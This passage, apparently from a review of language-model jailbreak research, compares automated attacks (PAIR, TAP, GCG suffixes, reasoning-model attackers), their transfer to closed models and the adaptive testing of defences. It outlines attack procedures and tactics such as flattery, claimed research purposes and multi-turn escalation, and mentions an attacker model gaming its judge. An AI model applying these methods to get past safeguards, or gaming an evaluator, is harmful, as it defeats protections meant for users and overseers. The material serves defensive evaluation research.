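| GPT-4 | 48% | needs weights | 3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | needs weights | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | needs weights | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | needs weights | 17% |

PAIR's results on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini are the strongest part of the case. It jailbroke all three on about half the requests or more, without a surrogate model or human intervention. A developer who tested GPT-4 only with the old templates would have seen an average success rate of 3%, while a cheap automatic attack could reach 48%.

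PAIR did much worse against Llama-2 and the two Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive safety training and suggest that an attacker might need to rewrite PAIR's instructions by hand to break them. Some of the few successes may also be the judge's mistakes. PAIR stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so even a judge with a low false positive rate could wrongly accept one of up to 90 replies per request. Missed jailbreaks distort the success rate less, because the search continues and may succeed later.

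The comparison with GCG also needs care. GCG scored only 2% on Llama-2 here, but Zou and colleagues reported 56% for attacks on individual AdvBench behaviours, using different requests and judges. PAIR's lead on Llama-2 is only two requests in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

### What developers can learn from readable prompts

A GCG suffix shows a developer that the model has a weakness, but usually not what the weakness is. PAIR's prompts are easier to interpret. When Chao and colleagues tried PAIR's three sets of instructions separately on Vicuna, the role-play version found jailbreaks for 82 of the 88 requests that PAIR had broken in the main experiment. Appeals to authority were usually the least effective. A safety team could reasonably conclude that Vicuna needed more training on fictional scenes. Chao and colleagues propose using PAIR's output to build training data.

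Readable prompts are useful for finding and fixing the weaknesses that other readable prompts would exploit, but training a model on them might not protect it against GCG's gibberish suffixes. When Jain and colleagues trained a model on hand-written attacks, GCG's success rate hardly changed.

Readable prompts also get past perplexity filters more often. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on undefended models and retried them with a perplexity filter in place. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 81%, while GCG's fell from 56% to 3%. PAIR's rate fell further on GPT-3.5, from 51% to 17%, so a prompt can be readable to a person and still have too high a perplexity to pass the filter.

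SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters several copies of a prompt and compares the model's replies, reduced PAIR's success rate more than the other defence did, from 88% to 39% on Vicuna and from 48% to 25% on GPT-4. It reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 5%. PAIR could not revise its prompts in response to either defence, so an attacker who kept searching with the defence switched on might have succeeded more often.

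### What TAP adds

PAIR has an inefficiency that a human attacker would notice. A stream follows one line of revision, and if the attacker model takes a bad turn, the remaining prompts in that stream may go to waste. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, addressed this with TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. TAP works in rounds:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt it has kept from the previous round.
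2. An evaluator model reads the variations and removes those that are unlikely to work, including ones that have drifted away from the original request.
3. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies.
4. If no reply is a full jailbreak, TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts and begins the next round with them.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, which carries a fixed number of the best candidates from one round to the next. If TAP keeps ten prompts and writes four variations of each, it has 40 candidates. If the evaluator then removes half as off-topic, the target receives the other 20, and the ten with the best scores go through to the next round. PAIR corresponds roughly to one path through this tree.

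The off-topic check removes prompts that have drifted from the original request, which is a common failure of attacker models. An attacker model asked to make "Write a tutorial on [forbidden task]" more acceptable may turn it into a question about the history of the subject. The target answers that question, but the answer is useless to the attacker. Removing such prompts early reduces the number of queries to the target.

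Graded scores help an attack select which prompts to keep. A yes-or-no judge gives every failed prompt the same 0, whereas TAP's evaluator scores replies on a scale where 10 is a success. A reply that gives part of the requested information can score higher than a flat refusal, and TAP can build on the prompt that produced it. These scores serve as a rougher substitute for the loss that guides GCG, since they may not distinguish one flat refusal from another.

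On a set of AdvBench requests, Mehrotra and colleagues raised success against GPT-4 from 60% with the best earlier method to 90% with TAP, using fewer queries. Against GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, success rose from 78% to 94%. They also tested TAP on GPT-4 Turbo with branching and pruning removed separately. The full version succeeded on 84% of requests, but the version without branching, in which the attacker wrote a single variation per round, succeeded on only 48%. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full version, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. So branching seems to find most of the extra jailbreaks, and pruning mainly reduces the number of queries.

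### Whether better language models make better attackers

GCG improves when researchers find a better search procedure. PAIR and TAP can also improve when someone uses a newer attacker model, and supporters expect them to get stronger as language models do. The first evidence was mixed. In the PAIR paper, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 88% of the time with Mixtral as the attacker and 78% with Vicuna itself, a smaller model, but only 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by the paper's figures. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because its replies were harder to force into the right format.

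Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the effect of safety training from the comparison by fine-tuning each of 22 open models on close to 1,500 harmful examples until it stopped refusing. They then tested these attackers against 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings, using the first 50 requests in HarmBench. Each pairing could involve four attacks: PAIR, TAP, a method that rephrased requests using persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which started a conversation harmlessly and escalated over several turns. An attack counted as successful if HarmBench's judge accepted any of up to 25 replies.

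To measure general ability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher exam scores did better, in an almost straight line, and the rank correlation between score and average success was above 0.84. But targets with higher scores were harder to break. The researchers therefore modelled success by the gap between attacker and target:

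gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. For a typical target, their fitted line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker that scores 60% on the exam would succeed on about 8% of requests against a target that scores 80%. The predicted success rate is about 71% if the scores are reversed, and about 31% if the two models are equally capable.

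This result supports a qualified version of the claim about attackers. A stronger language model makes a stronger attacker against any fixed target, so a system that withstood PAIR last year may not withstand it with this year's attacker. But stronger models also tend to be harder targets, so a test that keeps using the same attacker will become easier to pass for reasons unrelated to safety training. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will also succeed less often as targets improve, representing those testers with an assumed exam score of 89.8%. I would put less weight on that forecast because an exam score is a poor measure of how well a person can trick a chatbot, and people learn new methods.

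 The forecast also assumes that attack methods stay much as they are.

The gap doesn't explain why the three Llama-2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attack far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect unusually heavy safety training. Every closed model in the study also had a higher exam score than the best attacker, which reached about 62%, so the study tested the newest targets only against weaker attackers. Its prediction for an equally capable attacker comes from the fitted curve.

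Attack success correlated more strongly with attackers' exam scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on an understanding of people and persuasion. The correlation can't establish this, because models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested a simpler setup with more capable attackers. They used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. Each attacker received a single set of instructions and a harmful request, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build trust and escalate slowly. They tested nine targets on 70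 requests, and three language models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5.

The headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests for which any of the four attackers got the top score from any of the nine targets at any point. With 36 pairings and ten turns each, every request had up to 360 chances, so the figure describes the whole experiment rather than a typical attack. The share of individual replies with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for requests about cybercrime.

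The results for each attacker are more informative. The last row of the table is a control, in which a model without the extra reasoning received the same instructions but fewer requests.

| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (control) | not given | 0.89 |

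Only four of the control's 900 exchanges earned the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack. Their own results make this doubtful as a general rule. Qwen3, a reasoning model, scored lower than the control on average harm, and they used only one model as a control. Panfilov and colleagues also got high success rates from ordinary models with more elaborate attack procedures. Reasoning may let an attacker succeed with simpler instructions, which would still matter because it would lower the skill a person needs to launch an attack.

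Results varied as much between targets as between attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests at some point, GPT-4o to 61%, OpenAI's o4-mini to 34%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of 70). When the researchers sent the requests directly, without an attacker, even DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to only about 4%, so the conversations made a large difference.

The scores are somewhat uncertain. The 2025 preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver) reports only moderate agreement among the three judges on exact scores, although the judges ranked replies similarly. The researchers checked some answers for accuracy but could not check them all, so a detailed but incorrect answer may have scored a 5.

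A model can be a strong attacker without high general ability. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for prompts that work. Some have only a billion parameters but can jailbreak much larger models. An exam score would badly underestimate such an attacker. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that models trained to break one target often do poorly against newer ones.

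### Attackers that refuse to attack

Unlike GCG, an attack that uses a language model as the attacker can fail because of the attacker's own safety training. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the material it had obtained as harmful and withdrew from the conversation. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. A developer who saw only the low success rate might wrongly conclude that the target had resisted the attack.

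Fine-tuning solves most of this, as Panfilov and colleagues showed, but it requires the attacker model's weights or an interface for retraining it. An attack that only queries its target may therefore still need considerable access to the attacker model. This is a minor obstacle for attackers, since capable open-weight models are free to download. But it means the best available attacker model may be weaker than the best closed models, unless a developer uses its own model to attack itself.

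### Searches that stay close to familiar tricks

Attacker models reuse a few approaches, even though they can write many other kinds of prompts. In the reasoning-model study, 85% of the attackers' messages used flattery or other ways of building rapport, 69% claimed an educational or research purpose, and 66% set up a hypothetical situation. Most of these approaches were already in the attackers' instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond them. PAIR's dependence on role-play and worked examples also suggests that attacker models use a narrow range of approaches.

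Panfilov and colleagues mention tricks that humans discovered and automated methods tend not to produce unaided, such as putting a request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. Once someone has found such a trick, an engineer can add it to the attacker model's instructions. Query-only attacks are therefore good at applying known ideas to many requests but less good at finding new kinds of weakness. They are also unlikely to find a string of gibberish that works, since the attacker model writes ordinary language.

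### What a failed search means

PAIR's 0% success rate on Claude 2.1 is a good result for that model, but it covers only one attack and 100 requests. PAIR's true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%. Other attacks could do far better, as gradient-based ones did on Llama-2 when Xu and colleagues compared them with PAIR and TAP.

Supporters of query-only tests can fairly reply that a failed GCG search proves little either, and that outsiders can't run one on a closed model. But a failed PAIR search is harder to interpret, because its strength also depends on the attacker model. According to the line fitted by Panfilov and colleagues, against a target with an exam score of 80%, an attacker that scored 60% would succeed on 8% of requests, and one that also scored 80% would succeed on 31%. A developer who reports a low success rate should therefore also report which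 attacker model was used, whether that model refused, and how many attempts it had.

Changes to the defence can also make a search fail. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message sent to the target, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had sought something harmful. With this instruction in place and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the highest harm score in each conversation fell from an average of 4.02 to 2.55. They did not redesign the attack to get around the instruction, so the result shows how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

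## The case for testing against the strongest adaptive attacker, whatever the access

An attacker who meets a new safeguard will usually change approach. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most tests of language-model defences ignore this, because researchers either reuse old attack prompts or run a published algorithm such as GCG without adjusting it. They think a tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, and adapt the attack accordingly. They do not consider a defence robust if any attack succeeds, whether it uses gradient search, a language model or a person.

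On this view, developers don't have to guess which kind of attacker they will face. Cryptographers have long similarly required a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. But the main evidence comes from a decade of failed defences for image classifiers.

### The precedent of image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting such images and broke them all by fitting the attack to each one. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

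A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed even though the classifier had the same weaknesses. New attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One team had reported that its model classified 80% of attacked images correctly. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the result for a model that used only adversarial training, in which fresh attacks are generated throughout training.

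In that team's own results, the white-box attack left the model 80% accurate, but images crafted on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so when the attacker without them does better, the white-box attack is probably not working properly. Similarly, PAIR did better than GCG on Vicuna in the PAIR paper. Someone with Vicuna's weights could have run PAIR too, so GCG's result understated what a white-box attacker could do.

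By 2020 nearly all new defences included some kind of adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 recent defences and still broke all of them. The teams that proposed these defences had often tested them with an attack that had broken a different defence. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and sometimes an attack that used only the model's outputs did better than one that used gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general.

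Some defences survived, including adversarial training, whose claims Athalye and colleagues could not overturn. Tests with old attacks had made it look no better than several defences that later failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says it works poorly on large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and doesn't protect against kinds of attack left out of the training.

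### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks. A third type uses a separate classifier to filter inputs or outputs, and the last relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

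The team used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker ran GCG as Zou and colleagues had published it.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that read a description of the defence and made five attempts in each session. Training then adjusted its weights towards the prompts that scored best.
- The search attacker worked much like TAP, but drew on a growing collection of promising prompts and could send up to 800 queries.
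- The human attackers took part in an online competition.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight defences with search and human attackers, three with reinforcement learning alone, and the remaining one with both reinforcement learning and gradients.

The table gives some of the results for search. The tests used AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office and travel tasks. The "fixed" columns show how often the benchmark's standard attack succeeded.

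| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
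| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini results are the best argument for adaptive testing. A developer who used only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model was immune with or without a defence, yet the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. Spotlighting reduced that rate to 47%, which suggests that a defence can help without being robust. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

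Even where filters helped, they reduced the number of ordinary tasks that models completed. Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defence.

For one defence, MELON, the team measured how much an attacker gains from knowing about it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Knowing the defence helped, but most of the success came from trying repeatedly and learning from the replies.

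### What the results show about jailbreaks and gradients

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten dealt with prompt injection. On HarmBench requests, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. Against both defences, the attacker scored its attempts by the probability the model gave to a harmful reply. This required intermediate access, so the results do not show how well an attacker who saw only text would have done.

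Circuit Breakers had also failed against attackers with access to the weights. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate on both released models by attacking them in their internal token space. Two teams with different access thus broke the same defence completely, as one would expect if adapting to a defence matters more than access.

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, because there are so many possible prompts and a small change in wording can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. However, they tried the gradient attack only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning. Their recommendation is therefore based more on earlier experience with these attacks than on their own experiments.

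Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defences suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Still, their tests missed some of the defences most likely to survive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions, but leaves open whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

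### Human participants and automated search

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their text and try again. Each challenge had at least one successful participant.

The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Nasr and colleagues note that the search's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have broken more scenarios. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So a large group found weaknesses that the search missed, but there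 is little evidence that a typical participant was better than the search.

The participants were not told whether a defence was in place. They adapted to what they saw the agent do, but lacked the full knowledge that Nasr and colleagues think a tester should give an attacker. Better-informed participants might have succeeded with fewer attempts.

A competition is useful for showing that a defence can fail, but its success rate per submission doesn't reliably measure how often the defence will fail. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting in place and 29% without it. The entrants had very different skills, and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker.

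Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers used to find the strongest attacks on image classifiers by white-box optimisation, whereas human experts often devise the best attacks on language models. Developers therefore can't rely on an algorithm to find the worst case.

### Counting the best attack for each request

When testers have several attacks, they can report the success rate of the best one, or count a request as broken if any attack breaks it. Athalye and colleagues recommend the second method for images. If s(a, x) is 1 when attack a succeeds on request x and 0 otherwise, the two rates for n requests are

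best single attack = maxₐ [(1/n) × Σₓ s(a, x)]

best attack for each request = (1/n) × Σₓ [maxₐ s(a, x)]

Suppose GCG succeeds on 40 of 100 requests, PAIR succeeds on 30, and 10 requests are in both groups. GCG, the better single attack, has a success rate of 40%, but the two attacks together succeed on 60%.

Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as PAIR's repeated attempts do. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, four failed attacks on the same request will produce at least one false success about 19% of the time. Strong attackers may make this worse by learning to satisfy the judge without doing what the judge is supposed to check for. Nasr and colleagues saw their reinforcement-learning attacker do this and checked all the successful attacks by hand.

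### An attacker without a fixed budget

Athalye and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit an attacker's computation. They say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues agree, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. This conflicts with the proposal in *Baseline Defenses* to define attackers by how much computation they can use.

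Without a budget, the result of a test depends on how hard the testers tried. A 5% attack success rate might mean that the defence is strong or that the testers ran out of ideas, and two developers who both report 5% may have done very different amounts of work. Rando and colleagues point out that image researchers could compare results because they had agreed on how far an attacker could change each pixel. Language-model researchers have no comparable limit. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat the test.

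Image researchers partly solved this problem with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the worst result for each image. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covers more than 120 defended models. It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy figure, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The AutoAttack score makes models comparable, and the second figure can reflect attacks that AutoAttack missed. Language-model developers could report a similar pair of figures, though they might start training their models to resist the standard attacks. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target.

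Adaptive tests can also have a fixed budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave language models 15 rounds to attack AI agents, with the attackers revising their approach after each reply. The success rate rose from 0–1% in the first round to 8.3–19.0% over all 15. Some of this increase may come from more attempts, since an attack with a 1% chance per round would succeed about 14% of the time over 15 independent rounds even if the attacker learned nothing. Results also depended on the attacker and the task. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone. Attacks had similar overall success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

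A developer who accepts the case for adaptive testing must still decide how many attackers to test against, which tasks to include and when to stop. Athalye and colleagues add that a defence changed after a test needs a new attack designed for the new version, so the developer will have to pay for more testing.

### Where the three views part

Supporters of the three views could agree on all these results and still spend a testing budget differently, because they disagree about transfer and about what access attackers can get. Gradient-based tests matter much more to the developer of a closed model if suffixes found on open models work on it. A company that offers log-probabilities or fine-tuning also gives outsiders more than text to work with.

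A third dispute is over whether tests should account for the computation and labour an attack takes. A test with an unlimited attacker ignores both, but real attackers and developers have to choose between methods that need very different amounts of them. The last dispute is about what attackers do. If nearly all of them write prompts by hand, query-only tests cover most of the danger, but a developer who expects even a few skilled attackers to study its defences has more reason to run an adaptive test.

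## Whether suffixes found on open models work on closed ones

An attacker who can't run GCG on a closed model can run it on an open one and paste the resulting suffix into the closed model's chat window. Researchers have tried this since 2023, and success rates on closed models have ranged from 0% to more than 80%.

### The first tests on commercial models

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes for their transfer tests. They optimised two on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, starting from different random seeds, and the third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco. Each search used 25 harmful requests and ran for 500 steps. They then added the suffixes to 388 new requests, sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models, and counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a request as a success.

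| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
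| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The first two rows are baselines. GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests with no attack, and 13.1% when the prompt told it to begin with "Sure, here's". The better Vicuna suffix raised the rate about 21 percentage points above what that instruction achieved. Claude 2 refused all 388 requests without a suffix, and the four suffixes together worked on about eight of them.

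In the last row, which Zou and colleagues call an ensemble, the attacker gets four tries at each request. This fairly represents an attacker who can keep trying, but a single suffix usually did much worse. Joining the suffixes into one long string made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer prompt and asked what the user meant.

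The PaLM-2 figures need a further adjustment. Zou and colleagues ran the other commercial models at settings that made their replies nearly repeatable, but they let PaLM-2 vary its replies, drew eight for each prompt, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. If every request had the same chance p of success on each reply, a score of 36.1% would imply

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.361, so p ≈ 5.4%

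Some requests were surely easier than others, which would make the average chance per reply higher than this figure. That average could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

Adding Guanaco to the search seemed to raise success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. But this compares one suffix with the better of two others, and another run might have given a different result. Zou and colleagues also found that, in the run on four models, success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the suffix kept improving slightly on the source models. An attacker therefore can't tell when to stop from the source models' loss alone.

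A person can also get more out of a transferred suffix by rewording the request. One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. Nearly all of them then worked with the suffix attached. Rewording alone might account for some of these successes, but the result suggests that the table understates how often a person with a suffix could succeed on GPT-3.5.

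### How GPT-4 could score both 47% and 4%

Chao and colleagues also tested transfer in the PAIR paper. They sent prompts that had jailbroken one model to other models, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| Attack and source model | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, from Vicuna | source | 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
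| PAIR, from Vicuna | source | 1% | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 71% | 2% | 65% | source | 2% | 0% | 44% |

These percentages exclude prompts that failed on the source model. GCG had broken Vicuna on 56 of the 100 requests and PAIR on 88, so the same percentage represents more successes for PAIR. On GPT-3.5, GCG's 57% comes to about 32 requests and PAIR's 52% to about 46. On GPT-4, GCG succeeded on about two requests and PAIR on about 24.

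PAIR's readable prompts transferred to GPT-4 and Gemini much better than GCG's suffixes did, but they still did worse than a direct attack. PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48 requests when it could query GPT-4 itself, twice as many as with prompts written for Vicuna. An attacker who can query the target therefore has little reason to develop PAIR prompts on another model, except to avoid sending the target's provider many failed attempts.

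Zou and colleagues reported a 46.9% success rate for GCG on GPT-4, while Chao and colleagues reported 4%, but the two teams ran different tests. Zou and colleagues attacked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with universal suffixes, optimised on 25 requests and at least two models at once, and allowed four tries at each request. Chao and colleagues attacked a preview version from January 2024 with suffixes that were each optimised on a single request and a single model, and allowed one try. The requests and judges also differed.

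The number of tries explains only a small part of the gap, because the best single suffix in the earlier test still reached 34.5%. The suffixes don't seem to explain all of it either, since the batch that scored 4% on GPT-4 scored 57% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had probably changed between the tests. Zou and colleagues had shared preliminary results with OpenAI before publishing, which gave the company time to train the model against such suffixes or block them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, and neither team ran both kinds of suffix on both versions of the model.

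### Open models that the suffixes did not break

A test on open models avoids some of this uncertainty, because the researchers know which version they are attacking and what surrounds it. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the transfer experiment on 13 open models. They used the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues had found to produce transferable suffixes: Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna plus both sizes of Guanaco. They made three suffixes with each group.

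Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge and measured the gain from each suffix:

gain = success rate with the suffix − success rate without it

They counted a negative gain as zero. They also tested each suffix on the same 25 requests used to find it, so unfamiliar requests could not explain a failure on another model.

Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. The results were worst on six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families. Their developers had used preference training, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse answers. On Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. The suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5, which had not received preference training, so preference training does not account for all the failures.

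Meade and colleagues then ran GCG on the preference-trained models, singly and in pairs, to see whether source models that were harder to attack would give better suffixes, but they did not. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa, even though both models are from the same family.

This failure was partly due to suffixes that barely worked on their source model, which makes them a poor test of transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average, and two of the three obtained no harmful answers from it. Chao and colleagues avoided this problem by transferring only prompts that had worked on the source model, but the resulting transfer rates don't reflect how hard it may be to find such prompts.

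The suffixes worked much better against models trained to refuse by example. Meade and colleagues trained one such model by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations that included answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time, which made it look almost as safe as the original. But GCG broke the copy within a few steps and took far longer to break the original. Suffixes from other models also transferred well to Koala-7B and Saferpaca-7B, two other models trained on examples. Saferpaca gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of requests without a suffix, so testing it only on these requests would have missed the weakness.

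When a suffix did work on one of these models, it usually worked on new requests too, including requests about subjects that weren't used in the search. Suffixes therefore seem to transfer much more reliably between requests than between models.

Meade and colleagues also tried their suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using the refusal-phrase rule to judge responses, they reproduced the earlier success on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put these results in an appendix and didn't rely on them, because OpenAI might have patched the models against such suffixes without announcing it, and because outsiders don't know which filters and hidden instructions surround a closed model. If a suffix fails, the model may have resisted it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. A patch against published suffixes might also not work against new ones.

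They claim only that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that none exist. They also ask researchers to say how many searches they ran. A paper that reports only its best suffix can make transfer look much easier than it is.

### Attempts to make suffixes transfer better

GCG's loss does not reward transfer, so several teams have changed the search to find suffixes that transfer better. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, first tried a simpler approach, generating many suffixes and keeping the best one.

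They ran ordinary GCG once for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Mistral-7B v0.2, suffixes transferred from another model succeeded 22% of the time on the requests they were made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 82% of all the requests. On Vicuna, the rates were 50% and 94%. Picking the best of 50 suffixes raises the score by luck alone, but if every suffix had the same 22% chance on each request, the best would reach only about 35%.

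Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than one suffix in ten is this effective, which helps explain why other teams reached such different conclusions. If one suffix in 20 works on a given target, a researcher who makes three suffixes has a 14% chance of having one that works, and an attacker who makes 50 has a 92% chance. But the attacker still has to find out which suffix works. Huang and colleagues used the target's replies to choose the best suffix for each pair of source and target models. Testing 50 suffixes on 50 requests takes 2,500 prompts, although a real attacker could stop much sooner.

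Their second idea was to change the loss. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. Huang and colleagues look for a suffix that both produces the target string and keeps the activations away from this direction:

L = −(1 − β) × log p(target | request + suffix) + β × Σ (r · h)²

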